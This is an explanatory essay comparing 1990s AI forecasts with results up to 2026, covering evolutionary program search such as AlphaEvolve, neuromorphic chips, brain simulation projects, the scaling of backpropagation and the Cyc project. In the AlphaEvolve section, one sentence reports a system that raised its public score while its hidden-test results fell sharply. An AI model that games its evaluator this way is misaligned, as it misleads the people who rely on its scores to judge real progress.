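The best-known recent successes come from evolving programs, as Koza did. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to change some of them, runs the results and breeds from those that score best. Koza's software swapped randomly chosen pieces of code between programs and occasionally changed a variable or a command. AlphaEvolve's language model instead makes "intelligent, syntactically-aware modifications" that draw on the logic of the parent programs and on the user's advice, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

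This removes an obstacle that Koza described. His random first generations contained designs of many sizes, but the best ones usually had only a few working parts. A random design with many parts almost never works, because all the parts must fit together at once. A language model has learned how parts usually fit together from a great deal of human-written code, so it can change several of them and still produce a program that runs.

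AlphaEvolve improved the best known methods for 14 matrix-multiplication problems. *AlphaEvolve* reports a method that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's work of 1969. Google DeepMind (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve used 15 mutations to evolve parts of a gradient-based search procedure, which then found the new algorithms.

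Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, also used the system to find mathematical structures that strengthen proofs that some problems are hard to solve even approximately. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a similar open-source system to study how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing certain patterns. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports competitive results with a language model that anyone can download, so the approach does not depend on Google's models.

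How much the evolution contributes is less clear. Risi (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared elaborate systems with two simple ways of using a language model to search for programs. The simple ones did as well or better in every field tested, from mathematical bounds to machine-learning competitions. The way people had set up the problem mattered more, especially the range of programs they included in the search.

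In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems, each with 100 rounds of search. The winning program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one, and most of the search went into dead-end branches. The most common edits adjusted numbers in the program, although structural changes were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Failed variations also recur in natural selection, which has had far more than 100 rounds.

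### How far the late success supports the 1990s forecasts

Koza's forecast was fairly accurate. He correctly expected a loop of variation, testing and selection to find designs that experts would respect. But he mistakenly relied on more computing power for the same kind of search, whereas the large improvement came from models trained by backpropagation, which produced better mutations.

Recent work offers little support for the larger hope that evolution would build an intelligent machine. De Garis wanted evolution to produce the networks themselves, but in today's systems gradient training produces the network, and evolution then adjusts its weights or uses it to help with a search. Sarkar and colleagues' small language model is the main exception, and the computation it needed shows why companies don't train large models this way. Mutations that need less computation might narrow the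 gap with gradient training, so this judgement applies only to methods up to 2026.

AlphaEvolve also depends on people to define success. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator that scores every candidate. For matrix multiplication, the evaluator can check that the answer is right and count the multiplications. Even this kind of check can mislead. Pelleriti and colleagues found that on one programming problem, a system raised its public score while its result on hidden tests fell sharply. A machine that evolved general intelligence would also need a fitness test for general wisdom and social skills, which none of the 1990s plans included.

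## Neuromorphic chips and brain imitation, compared with what was built

Bostrom's list of bottom-up methods also included neuromorphic engineering. Its founder, Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology, made a forecast about energy but gave no date for human-level AI. He argued in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990) that digital computers would soon reach their physical limits while still using millions of times more energy than a brain for the same work. He thought engineers could close that gap only by building circuits that work like nerve cells.

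### Mead's argument from energy

Mead started from a microprocessor that performed 10 million operations a second on one watt, which is 10⁻⁷ joules for each operation. He put the brain at about 10¹⁶ operations a second on a few watts, or roughly 10⁻¹⁶ joules each, so the brain was a billion times more efficient. He expected digital chips to improve by another factor of a hundred before transistors became too small to work. A digital machine that matched the brain would then still need

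10¹⁶ operations per second × 10⁻⁹ joules = 10⁷ watts,

the output of a small power station.

Mead found two causes for the energy wasted by digital chips. They use most of their energy charging the wires between transistors, and they switch about 10,000 transistors to do one operation. An analogue circuit can do the same operation with a few. For example, two currents that flow into one wire add together, so addition needs no logic gates. Mead's group built artificial retinas on this principle, and he reported that such chips used 10,000 times less power than comparable digital ones.

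Digital chips became far more energy-efficient than Mead thought possible. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, list Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI, at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second on 700 watts. That figure assumes the chip can skip half of a network's weights. Without skipping, each operation uses about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 2,800 times less than Mead's limit, and 10¹⁶ operations a second would take 3.5 kilowatts. The H100 is about 30 times more efficient than Mead's analogue chips of 1990.

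An undated overview, *Neuromorphic & Neuroprosthetics*, nevertheless credits Mead with correctly predicting that computers would still use 10 million times more energy per instruction than the brain uses per synaptic event. That is about right for an ordinary processor. A 16-core processor running at 3.5 billion clock cycles a second on 150 watts uses about 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules per instruction if each core completes one instruction per cycle. But a single instruction on a graphics processor starts many multiplications, and multiplying numbers with fewer bits takes fewer transistors, so Mead's forecast failed for the calculations that neural networks need.

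Mead also predicted that in one or two decades a complete analogue system would fill a whole silicon wafer, the disc from which manufacturers normally cut hundreds of chips, and perform about 10¹³ operations a second on a few hundred milliwatts. Heidelberg University built a wafer-sized analogue system, BrainScaleS, but *BrainFreeze* lists its power use as 2.54 milliwatts per neuron. At that rate, about a hundred neurons would use all the power Mead allowed for the wafer. This comparison is a little unfair to BrainScaleS, which runs its neurons thousands of times faster than living ones. Mead thought faults and heat would make digital wafers unworkable, but the American company Cerebras has sold digital wafer-sized AI processors since 2019, using spare cores to work around faults and liquid to remove heat.

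### The first neural-network chips

Intel announced a commercial analogue chip for neural networks in 1989, after two of its managers had talked with Mead on a recruiting trip. The chip, called ETANN, had 64 neurons and 10,240 synapses, according to the Computer History Museum. WikiChip gives its speed as 2,000 million connections a second, enough to run the whole network almost 200,000 times a second. The processor in a good personal computer of that year ran at up to 20 million clock cycles a second.

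Few people had a use for such speed. The museum describes neural networks of the time as pretty much a dead end for applications and mentions one attempt to put the chip in a missile seeker. The computer columnist John Dvorak wrote that nobody at Intel knew "what to make of this thing". The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip* recalls that he also told readers something big was lurking in the technology. He was right about neural networks but not about analogue chips.

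Siemens and Adaptive Solutions sold digital neural-network chips in the early 1990s. Bell Labs had a chip called ANNA that could read about a thousand handwritten characters a second. None of these chips lasted, because ordinary processors kept getting faster and could run any program.

In October 1998 Bostrom wrote that a way of stacking chips, found by Irvine Sensors, might be very important for hardware networks. He thought it would relieve the shortage of connections that held such networks back. Stacking did become important to AI, but manufacturers use it mainly for the memory beside graphics processors like the H100.

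### How a spiking chip saves energy

A unit in a spiking network keeps a running total *V*. At each step it updates the total,

*V* ← λ*V* + Σ *wᵢsᵢ*,

where *sᵢ* is 1 if input *i* has just sent a spike and 0 otherwise, *wᵢ* is the weight of that connection, and λ is slightly below 1, so that old input fades. When *V* passes a threshold, the unit sends a spike and resets its total. Since every *sᵢ* is 0 or 1, the chip only has to add weights and never multiply them. An input that has not fired costs almost nothing.

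If a tenth of the units fire at each step and each unit has a tenth of the possible connections, the chip needs only 1% of the additions. A graphics processor normally also processes the zeros that represent silent units and missing connections.

The other saving comes from storing weights beside the circuits that use them. Loading one byte from a separate memory chip takes a thousand times as much energy as an addition, according to *Neuromorphic engineering*. Even the brain uses far more power for communication than for computing. Katti and colleagues cite estimates of 1.67 watts against 0.05 for its grey matter.

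Graphics processors get around this problem differently, by loading a weight once and applying it to many inputs at the same time. In *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this by running six neural-network layers on their own neuromorphic chip and on Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor. The table gives the results for three of the layers.

| Layer | Time, SpiNNaker2 | Time, A100 | Energy, SpiNNaker2 | Energy, A100 |
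|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights applied to one input | 0.111 ms | 0.012 ms | 0.064 mJ | 1.332 mJ |
| Image filter (convolution) | 3.035 ms | 0.053 ms | 2.195 mJ | 7.041 mJ |
| Weights applied to many inputs at once | 24.5 ms | 0.034 ms | 17.1 mJ | 4.2 mJ |

With one input, SpiNNaker2 used a twentieth of the energy but took nine times as long. With many inputs, it used four times as much energy and took about 700 times as long, mostly because it kept fetching data from memory outside the chip. Training a large language model is mainly many-input work, while a robot that has to react to one camera image at a time is closer to the single-input case.

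### From a million neurons to five billion

In 2014 IBM presented TrueNorth, a chip with a million neurons and 256 million synapses that ran on 65 milliwatts. DARPA had funded it under a programme to build a computer with the form and function of a mammal's brain. The University of Manchester's SpiNNaker instead simulated neurons in software on small, ordinary processor cores. Intel followed in 2017 with Loihi, which its researchers believed could do machine learning faster and more efficiently than graphics processors (Feldman 2017, *Intel Takes Aim at AI with New Neuromorphic Chip*).

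| System | Year | Neurons | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, one chip | 2014 | 1 million | 0.065 W | Retired |
| SpiNNaker, Manchester | 2018 | 235 million in the largest run | 0.36–1 W per chip | Research machine |
| Pohoiki Springs, Intel | 2020 | 100 million | Under 500 W | Research machine |
| Hala Point, Intel | 2024 | 1.15 billion | Up to 2,600 W | Research prototype at Sandia National Laboratories |
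| SpiNNaker2, Dresden | 2026 | About 5.2 billion | 8–77 kW for the chips | Software for the full machine unfinished |

The neuron counts for the two SpiNNaker machines come from *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (2025), by Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, who expected systems with more than 10 billion neurons by 2026. The Dresden machine has about half that many.

De Garis wanted to build a billion artificial neurons by 2001. Intel's Hala Point machine passed that number in 2024, 23 years after his target date. Intel compares its neuron count to that of an owl's brain, though the machine can't do what an owl does.

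Intel gives the machine's speed as 20 quadrillion operations a second, but in the same announcement it says the machine can process 380 trillion synapses and 240 trillion neuron operations a second. Even if each synapse counts as two operations, the total is only one quadrillion, so the machine must skip about 95% of the advertised operations. For the efficiency test, Intel's engineers removed nine-tenths of the network's connections and fed it random noise. The result, 15 trillion operations per second per watt, therefore shows how efficiently the hardware runs a very sparse network, but not whether such a network would perform a task well.

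Scholze and colleagues also found that the finished SpiNNaker2 chip reaches at most 2.7 trillion operations per second per watt, not the 6.4 that Katti and colleagues took from a 2019 paper. The higher figure had put SpiNNaker2 ahead of the H100's 5.65. The measured figure is almost the same as the H100's without skipping, although SpiNNaker2 uses a much older manufacturing process.

Hala Point can do about as much raw arithmetic as five H100s, counting skipped operations for both. The 35,000 chips in Dresden together match about 80 H100s. The AI company xAI had 100,000 H100s in one data centre by late 2024.

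### What people use the chips for

Most of the working demonstrations are small. Researchers have flown an insect-sized drone with Loihi and used SpiNNaker to recognise routes through vegetation the way ants do. Intel also lists demonstrations involving robotic arms, artificial skin and a sense of smell. Scholze and colleagues trained a network in ordinary software to recognise hand gestures from a special camera. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 94% to 92%, when they ran it on SpiNNaker2.

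The best cases are specialised, as two results from 2026 show. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (2026) describes a spiking design that reads emotional states from electrical brain signals in 18 microseconds, using 97.5% less energy than standard models. A team led by Yang Yuchao at Peking University built a chip that reconstructs the folded surface of the cortex from incomplete, noisy data. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, compares its speed with that of the A100, and Guangming Daily's *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 478 times faster.

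The Peking chip comes close to what Mead had in mind. The electrical conductance of its memory cells drifts after data is written to them. Engineers normally treat this drift as a defect, but Yang's team learned to predict it and used it for part of the calculation. Still, the chip speeds up only one kind of mathematical model, and the A100 it was compared with was already six years old.

The market for neuromorphic sensing and computing is tiny. The consultancy Yole Group valued it at $28 million in 2024, according to *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence*. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about four thousand times as much in its financial year to January 2025. Kudithipudi and colleagues repeated a forecast of $556.6 million for neuromorphic chips by 2026, which would require twentyfold growth in two years. Yole Group expected neuromorphic computing to reach only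 $412 million by 2029.

### What neuroscientists knew by 2012

Bostrom based his "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012 on his view that the brain might have as few as two or three learning rules. He wrote that scientists were "not very far from knowing what these rules are". One candidate was Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between two cells that are active together. He expected the brain to need at least a second rule, one that depended on reward.

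Mead was less hopeful. He wrote in 1990 that when his wafers arrived, in one or two decades, people would still understand the brain much less well than the technology.

Neuroscientists did make progress on both of Bostrom's rules. In the late 1990s Henry Markram and others found that the order of spikes matters. If an input spike arrives shortly before the receiving cell fires, the connection grows stronger, and if it arrives shortly afterwards, the connection weakens. A common formula for the change is

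Δ*w* = *A*₊e^(−Δ*t*/τ) if the input came first, and −*A*₋e^(−Δ*t*/τ) if it came second,

where Δ*t* is the time between the two spikes and τ is around 20 milliseconds. Other experiments showed that cells releasing the chemical dopamine signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. Theorists combined the two findings into three-factor rules, in which a synapse keeps a brief trace of recent spikes and changes only if a signal such as dopamine follows. All this was known by 2012, and Intel later built both kinds of rule into Loihi.

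These rules were still not enough to train a large network to do anything difficult. A synapse in the middle of the brain has to change in a way that improves behaviour many steps later, and neuroscientists had no agreed account in 2012, and have none now, of how it gets the information to do so. The list of rules has also grown. In 2017 Jeffrey Magee's group described a form of learning in the hippocampus that works across several seconds, far too long for the spike-timing rule. In 2025 Takaki Komiyama's group reported that synapses on different parts of the same neuron follow different rules.

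*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscience and AI researchers, called the science and engineering of learning "still in its infancy". One of its open questions is how language models could keep learning without damaging what they already know, as people do every night while they sleep.

Bostrom's guess had the right year for a breakthrough in neural networks, but the neuroscience he expected did not produce it. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition network, beat all its competitors and convinced many researchers that large neural networks work. Bostrom asked only for basic principles, and AlexNet's layers of units that each respond to a small patch of the picture do go back to studies of the visual cortex, but those studies date from around 1960. AlexNet used no discovery about the brain made after 1997, and it learned by backpropagation,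 which Bostrom had dismissed as biologically unrealistic.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Markram also led the most ambitious attempts to copy the brain in detail. When his Blue Brain project began in 2005, it aimed to build, within two to three years, an accurate software replica of a cortical column, a small cylinder of cortex with 10,000 neurons. Simulating the whole brain was a goal for later.

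The project announced a first model of a column on time, in November 2007. The full scientific account did not appear until 2015, when Markram and colleagues described in *Cell* a simulation of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a third of a cubic millimetre of young rat cortex. The simulation reproduced several patterns of activity seen in real tissue. But nobody had traced the wiring of that piece of cortex, so the software placed the connections by rules derived from samples.

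Bostrom had hoped that Blue Brain's success would give "hard evidence" of an upper limit on the computing power human intelligence needs. A simulated piece of rat cortex that performs no task can't provide this evidence, however accurate it is. Blue Brain ended in 2024 without simulating a whole brain.

In 2009 Markram said in a public talk that a human brain could be built within ten years. The European Union then chose his Human Brain Project for a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about a billion euros. It began in 2013, and the next year hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management. Markram lost control of the project, and it turned towards shared databases, brain atlases and computing tools. It ended in 2023, having cost about 600 million euros without simulating a human brain. One of its lasting results is SpiNNaker2, a neuromorphic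 chip it helped to pay for.

Emulating a particular brain requires a map of its connections as well as a model of its cells. In 2024 a large collaboration published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A simple spiking model based on the map correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding when the fly tastes sugar. The largest comparable map for a mammal, from 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. The human brain has about 700,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, and nobody has a map of its synapses that could be loaded into a machine like the one in Dresden.

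### Missing knowledge or the hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Her main example was neural networks, which did badly for decades on processors that ran instructions one after another, then did well on graphics chips developed for video games. By the same reasoning, spiking networks may have lost because graphics chips are bad at sparse, irregular work.

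Much of the history fits her account. Every company that made ordinary chips was paying for better digital manufacturing, and neuromorphic designers had no market of similar size. Furber (2023), in *Digital neuromorphic technology*, lists access to the newest manufacturing processes among the advantages of digital designs over analogue ones. Tobi Delbruck, a former student of Mead's, was harsher in a statement for Fellous and colleagues' report, saying that slavish imitation of the brain had held the field back while digital chips kept improving. Programming tools are also poor. Katti and colleagues name software, training and a lack of suitable applications as the main obstacles for Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2.

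But a shortage of hardware can't explain why the existing machines have done so little. By neuron count, 87 Hala Points would match Bostrom's figure for the human brain and draw 226 kilowatts. Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron, so matching his synapse count would take about 3,900 Hala Points and 10 megawatts. Mead coincidentally gave the same power figure for a digital brain. A large AI company could supply that much power, since the 100,000 H100s at xAI draw 70 megawatts, but nobody knows how to train such a machine. Most neuromorphic chips today run networks trained on graphics processors, much as Intel's customers trained ETANN with a personal computer in 1989.

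Hooker's argument can also account for the lack of a training method, since researchers who had graphics chips had little reason to look for one that suits spikes. Limited hardware and limited knowledge reinforced each other. The lack of a training method still seems the more important cause, because people can look for one in small simulations on any computer. AlexNet needed only two graphics processors. Kudithipudi and colleagues hope for a similar "AlexNet moment" and expect that it might come from a small system, but TrueNorth, Loihi and years of simulation have not produced one.

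Neuromorphic researchers now argue that their chips will be useful for some tasks, not that they will beat graphics processors at everything. Muir and Sheik (2025), in *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies*, admit to "several false starts" but think widespread commercial use is now in sight. Katti and colleagues think the chips are most promising for sensors and robots that must react immediately on little power, using networks trained elsewhere. They think data centres are unlikely to install racks of neuromorphic chips beside Nvidia's in the near future.

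Mainstream AI may also become better suited to neuromorphic chips. Some newer language models activate only a small part of the network for each word, and Scholze and colleagues point out that graphics processors handle very fine-grained versions of this badly. On a small language model designed to send few signals, SpiNNaker2 used 18 times less energy than an A100, though it took eight times as long. The chip can also train spiking networks itself. In one test, which used a version of backpropagation adapted to spikes, it needed 31% as much energy per training step as a consumer graphics card.

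## Backpropagation, the method that was expected not to scale

Most neuromorphic chips now run networks that learned by backpropagation, which Bostrom did not expect to work for large networks. In 1997 he wrote that it worked fine for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but that training time tended to "increase dramatically" as networks grew. It also needed a signed error for every output neuron, and he could not see where such detailed feedback would come from outside a few specialised tasks. He also objected that the brain does not learn this way, and hoped that Hebb's rule might scale better.

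### Why training was expected to take too long

Bostrom's worry about training time was close to expert opinion. Hinton, who helped to make backpropagation popular, wrote in his 1989 survey *Connectionist Learning Procedures* that the method was "inadequate, in its current form, for larger tasks". Hinton estimated that on a computer with one processor, learning time grows very roughly with the cube of the number of weights, *N*:

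time ∝ (work per example) × (number of examples) × (number of updates) ∝ *N* × *N* × *N*.

The work per example grows with *N* because the program uses every weight. The number of examples grows because a larger network can memorise more, about 2 bits per weight, so it needs more examples before it has to find general patterns. The growth in the number of updates was observed in experiments. The formula assumes that the program goes through all its examples before each update. By this rule, a network ten times as large takes a thousand times as long to train.

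Hinton warned that the last factor depends on the task, and cited a proof by Stephen Judd that it grows exponentially in the worst case. A worst-case result is weak evidence about ordinary tasks, but it gave pessimists another reason to doubt large networks. Hinton expected the biggest improvements to come from dividing networks into modules.

### What a training run costs

On the way forward through the network, each weight takes two operations: the program multiplies a signal by the weight and adds the product to a total. On the way back, the program uses each connection twice. It multiplies the error at the receiving unit by the weight, to work out how much the sending unit contributed. It also multiplies the same error by the sending unit's signal, to find the correction for the weight itself. Each step again takes a multiplication and an addition, so the way back costs four operations.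 For *N* weights and *D* examples, the total is

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

In *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*, Witbrock and Zagha (1989) describe training networks at 900 million connections a second on an experimental IBM machine with 566 processors. At six operations per connection, that is 5.4 billion operations a second, about half the machine's peak speed. They tested the implementation on NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text.

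| Network | Year | Weights | Connections used per example | Examples processed | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk | 1987 | 1.9 × 10⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁵ letters | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | 6 × 10⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁶ images | 2 × 10¹² |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 6 × 10⁷ | 7 × 10⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁸ images | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 4.05 × 10¹¹ | 4.05 × 10¹¹ | 1.56 × 10¹³ tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

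LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits, had about 8,000 units, near the limit Bostrom gave. AlexNet had 650,000. Both networks slide small filters across the picture, using each weight at many positions, so for them *N* has to be the number of connections, not weights. Llama 3.1 is a language model from Meta that reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is no longer among the best models, but Meta published its figures.

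Llama has about 22 million times as many weights as NETtalk. If the computation needed for training had grown with the cube of the number of weights, training Llama would have taken about 3 × 10³² operations, nearly eight million times the actual number. Sixteen thousand H100 chips can do the actual training in about ten weeks, but would need more than a million years under the cube rule.

The actual amount of computation is within a factor of three of what the square predicts. Two of Hinton's three factors therefore held up, including the number of examples, since Llama was trained on about 39 tokens per weight. The third no longer applies because programs now update the weights after each small batch of examples, and a large language model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times. Researchers already knew in the 1980s that they could update the weights before going through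 all the examples.

Growth with the square is still steep, since a network ten times as large takes a hundred times as much computing to train, so "dramatically" is a fair word. But Bostrom was wrong to conclude that people would need another learning rule, because they could buy enormous amounts of computing instead. They had a good reason to buy it once they saw how regularly more computing improved their models. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that each tenfold increase in computing cut the prediction error of their language models by about a tenth.

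In the 1990s that much computing was out of reach for most researchers. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics cards, but a good personal computer of 1997 would have needed about 150 years. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 could in principle have done it in four days, but nobody had yet collected and labelled the 1.2 million pictures AlexNet learned from. In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton said the method declined in the 1990s because computers were too slow and data sets were too small.

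Networks with many layers also had a fault that faster computers did not fix. The error signal shrank as it passed back through the layers. The units of the time passed on at most a quarter of it (apart from the effect of the weights), so after ten layers less than a millionth might remain, and the early layers hardly learned. AlexNet's units pass the signal on at full strength whenever they are active, and later designs added shortcuts around layers. Hinton's phrase "in its current form" was therefore accurate, because backpropagation scaled after people changed the networks it trained, though the rule for calculating the corrections stayed the same.

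### Error signals without human labels

Bostrom's second objection also described normal practice. In the paper that made backpropagation popular, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) defined a task by giving the desired outputs for every input, so somebody had to know those outputs. This was still a serious limitation in 2012, since AlexNet learned from pictures that people had labelled by hand.

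A language model gets its desired outputs from the text itself. Suppose a passage begins "Mary poured the water into the" and the next word is "kettle". The network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, perhaps 0.2 for "kettle" and 0.3 for "glass". The program then measures the error as

*E* = −log(probability of the token that actually came next),

and the error signal at each output is simply

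(probability given) − (1 for the token that came next, 0 for all others).

So "kettle" gets 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and should become more likely, while "glass" gets +0.3 and should become less likely. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so it receives that many signed errors at every position in the text. This is the detailed feedback that Bostrom thought nobody could supply, and it requires no human labeling.

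This idea was eight years old when Bostrom wrote. A section of Hinton's survey describes "self-supervised backpropagation", in which part of a sequence serves as the input and the next item as the desired output. He had speech recognition in mind and said it was not yet known whether the method would help. Nothing in the survey suggests that he expected it to teach a network grammar, geography and programming. To predict the next word well across trillions of words, a network has to pick up much of what the writers knew, and nobody could test that with the small text collections and slow computers of 1989.

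The objection still partly holds, because a machine acting in the world may learn only whether it succeeded, and no text reveals what each output should have been. Bostrom expected that Hebb's rule would need a second rule based on reward. Developers do now train language models further with rewards, but they still use backpropagation to do it. The survey describes an early version of this method by Paul Munro, in which a second network learns to predict the reward, and backpropagation carries the error signals through it to the network that acts.

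Hinton agreed with Bostrom about the brain. He knew of no evidence that nerve cells can send errors backwards through their connections, and he recommended backpropagation only to demonstrate what such learning can do. The objection was sound as biology, but engineers did not need a biologically realistic method.

### Who expected more of backpropagation

Supporters of backpropagation in the 1990s mostly defended it as useful engineering and put no dates on what it would achieve. *Supervised Learning*, a paper from about 1993 on the website of Paul Werbos, who had worked out the method in the 1970s, responds to the complaint about speed. It points out that even an overnight training run on a dedicated machine often takes far less money and labour than the alternatives.

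Yann LeCun had worked with Hinton in Toronto, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts, and then built networks at Bell Labs that read handwriting. In their 1998 paper on LeNet-5, he and his colleagues wrote that better recognition systems would come from relying more on automatic learning and less on hand-designed features. This forecast was right, but it concerned pattern recognition, not human-level AI.

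The best dated statement is a 1995 bet that Hinton showed at the end of his lecture. Vladimir Vapnik, who had helped to invent the support vector machine, a rival method, bet a dinner that by March 2005 no one in their right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. Even Larry Jackel, his boss at Bell Labs and the more optimistic of the two, bet only that some people would. Jackel was right, since banks were still using such networks to read cheques. But he lost a second bet, that by 2000 people would understand quantitatively why large networks trained on a lot of data work as well as they do.

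### Cyc's deadlines

Forecasters on the top-down side were much bolder about dates. Douglas Lenat, who started Cyc in 1984, believed that people and machines learn at the edge of what they already know, so a program that knows almost nothing learns very slowly. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) saw two ways to get it started. One was to find out what evolution had built into newborn brains, copy it, and let the machine grow up among people, which is nearly the plan Bostrom proposed eight years later. The other, which Lenat chose, was to write down the tens of millions of things everybody knows and then let the program learn the rest by reading.

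Cyc had about half a million entries at the time. Lenat expected it to have ten times as many by the middle of 1990 and ten times that by the end of 1994. He thought it would be cheaper from then on to let Cyc learn mostly by itself. He jokingly gave 1 September 1994 as the day when machines would learn.

| Forecast | What Lenat expected of Cyc | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | About 50 million entries | End of 1994 | About a million hand-written rules and facts in 1995 |
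| 1989 | Learning mostly on its own | About the end of 1994 | Did not happen |
| 1997–1998, in press reports | A generally intelligent machine | 2020 or 2025 | Did not happen |
| 2002 | Knowledge of 100 million things | 2007 | About 30 million after 40 years |

The first row is a little unfair. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, called the exact count a red herring, because one rule that professions rarely overlap replaces a million rules such as "Doctors are rarely plumbers." His team had also rebuilt much of the system around 1990. The date for independent learning is a better test, and by 1995 Lenat said only that Cyc was "moving toward the transition point" and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. According to *From Cyc to Intelligent Assistant*, the original plan was a series of ten-year efforts, the first to build the knowledge base and the second to add conversation. On that schedule,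 Cyc should have been able to hold a conversation by about 2004.

The 2002 forecast comes from The Kurzweil Library's *Firm aims to 'computerize' common sense* (2002), a summary of a CNN report. Lenat compared 100 million things with what a typical person knows. Yuxi Liu writes in *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, that it ended with 30 million rules after 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. That is about $7 a rule. Liu found no evidence of general intelligence, though Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, was secretive and outsiders could test very little.

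A lack of money does not explain the failure. Lenat's team spent more than the roughly 50 to 80 million dollars it would cost to rent 16,000 H100s for ten weeks, at two or three dollars an hour each. That estimate leaves out Meta's staff and its failed experiments. Nobody could have bought those chips in the 1990s, so the comparison shows how expensive hand-written knowledge is today, not that Lenat chose badly at the time.

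His argument for writing knowledge by hand was wrong. He pointed to sentences such as "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", where a reader must know something about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are. He wrote that word statistics do not resolve such questions. He also thought that the most basic facts, such as that you have to be awake to eat, hardly ever appear in print because everybody knows them. But by 2019, neural networks trained to predict missing words and then tuned on similar puzzles answered about 90% of a standard set of such questions correctly. People rarely write basic facts down, but they write sentences that make sense only if those facts are true, and a network can learn from those sentences.

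Lenat was right that learning from almost nothing is slow. Llama processed roughly a hundred thousand times as many words as a person hears by the age of twenty. Computers had become fast enough to make such slow learning practical.

He also foresaw some of the uses. In 1995 he expected software to turn outlines into finished sentences and paragraphs, first for legal boilerplate, then for ordinary email, and early in the next century for much freer kinds of writing. Language models now do all of this. Yet in 2016, six years before ChatGPT appeared, he still doubted the method that would make it possible. He told MIT Technology Review (*An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, 2016) that programs that excel at Go were very different from programs that could hold long conversations people would rely on for serious decisions.

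### The bitter lesson

Cyc fits a pattern that the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, found across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a general method that uses much more computing. Sutton argues that this happens because researchers plan as if their computers would stay the same, even though the price of computing keeps falling.

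Sutton's first example is chess, where Deep Blue won by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search succeeded in Go twenty years later, in programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the vocal tract, starting with a competition in the 1970s. In vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. He concluded that developers should build in only methods that can discover things, not what people have already discovered.

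Moravec had made much the same argument in 1998, when he described reading programs that improved once computers were fast enough to learn from samples. But no one in 1997 could have concluded from Sutton's lesson that backpropagation was the method to choose. He names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing, and a genetic algorithm is a form of search. De Garis relied on faster machines as firmly as anyone and still failed. Bostrom could have accepted the lesson and still rejected backpropagation, because he thought more computing would not make it scale. The two sides disagreed about a fact, how training time grows with size, and they needed large experiments to settle it.

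Sutton also chose his examples after the winners were known, and most of them are games or recognition tasks with clear right answers. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts that computing plus general methods keeps winning, but asks for what range of problems this is true. He suggests that there may be a different bitter lesson to learn from problems outside that range.

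### Is deep learning a bottom-up method?

Backpropagation is a bottom-up method by Bostrom's definition. He placed methods on a scale by how much direction they need from people, with Cyc at one extreme, and looked for ones that need less. Nobody at Meta wrote rules about kettles or demonstrators. His deeper argument was that experience determines most of the brain's wiring. Whether or not this is true of brains, it turned out to be true of machines. Engineers use nearly the same network design for text, pictures and sound, and training determines the rest.

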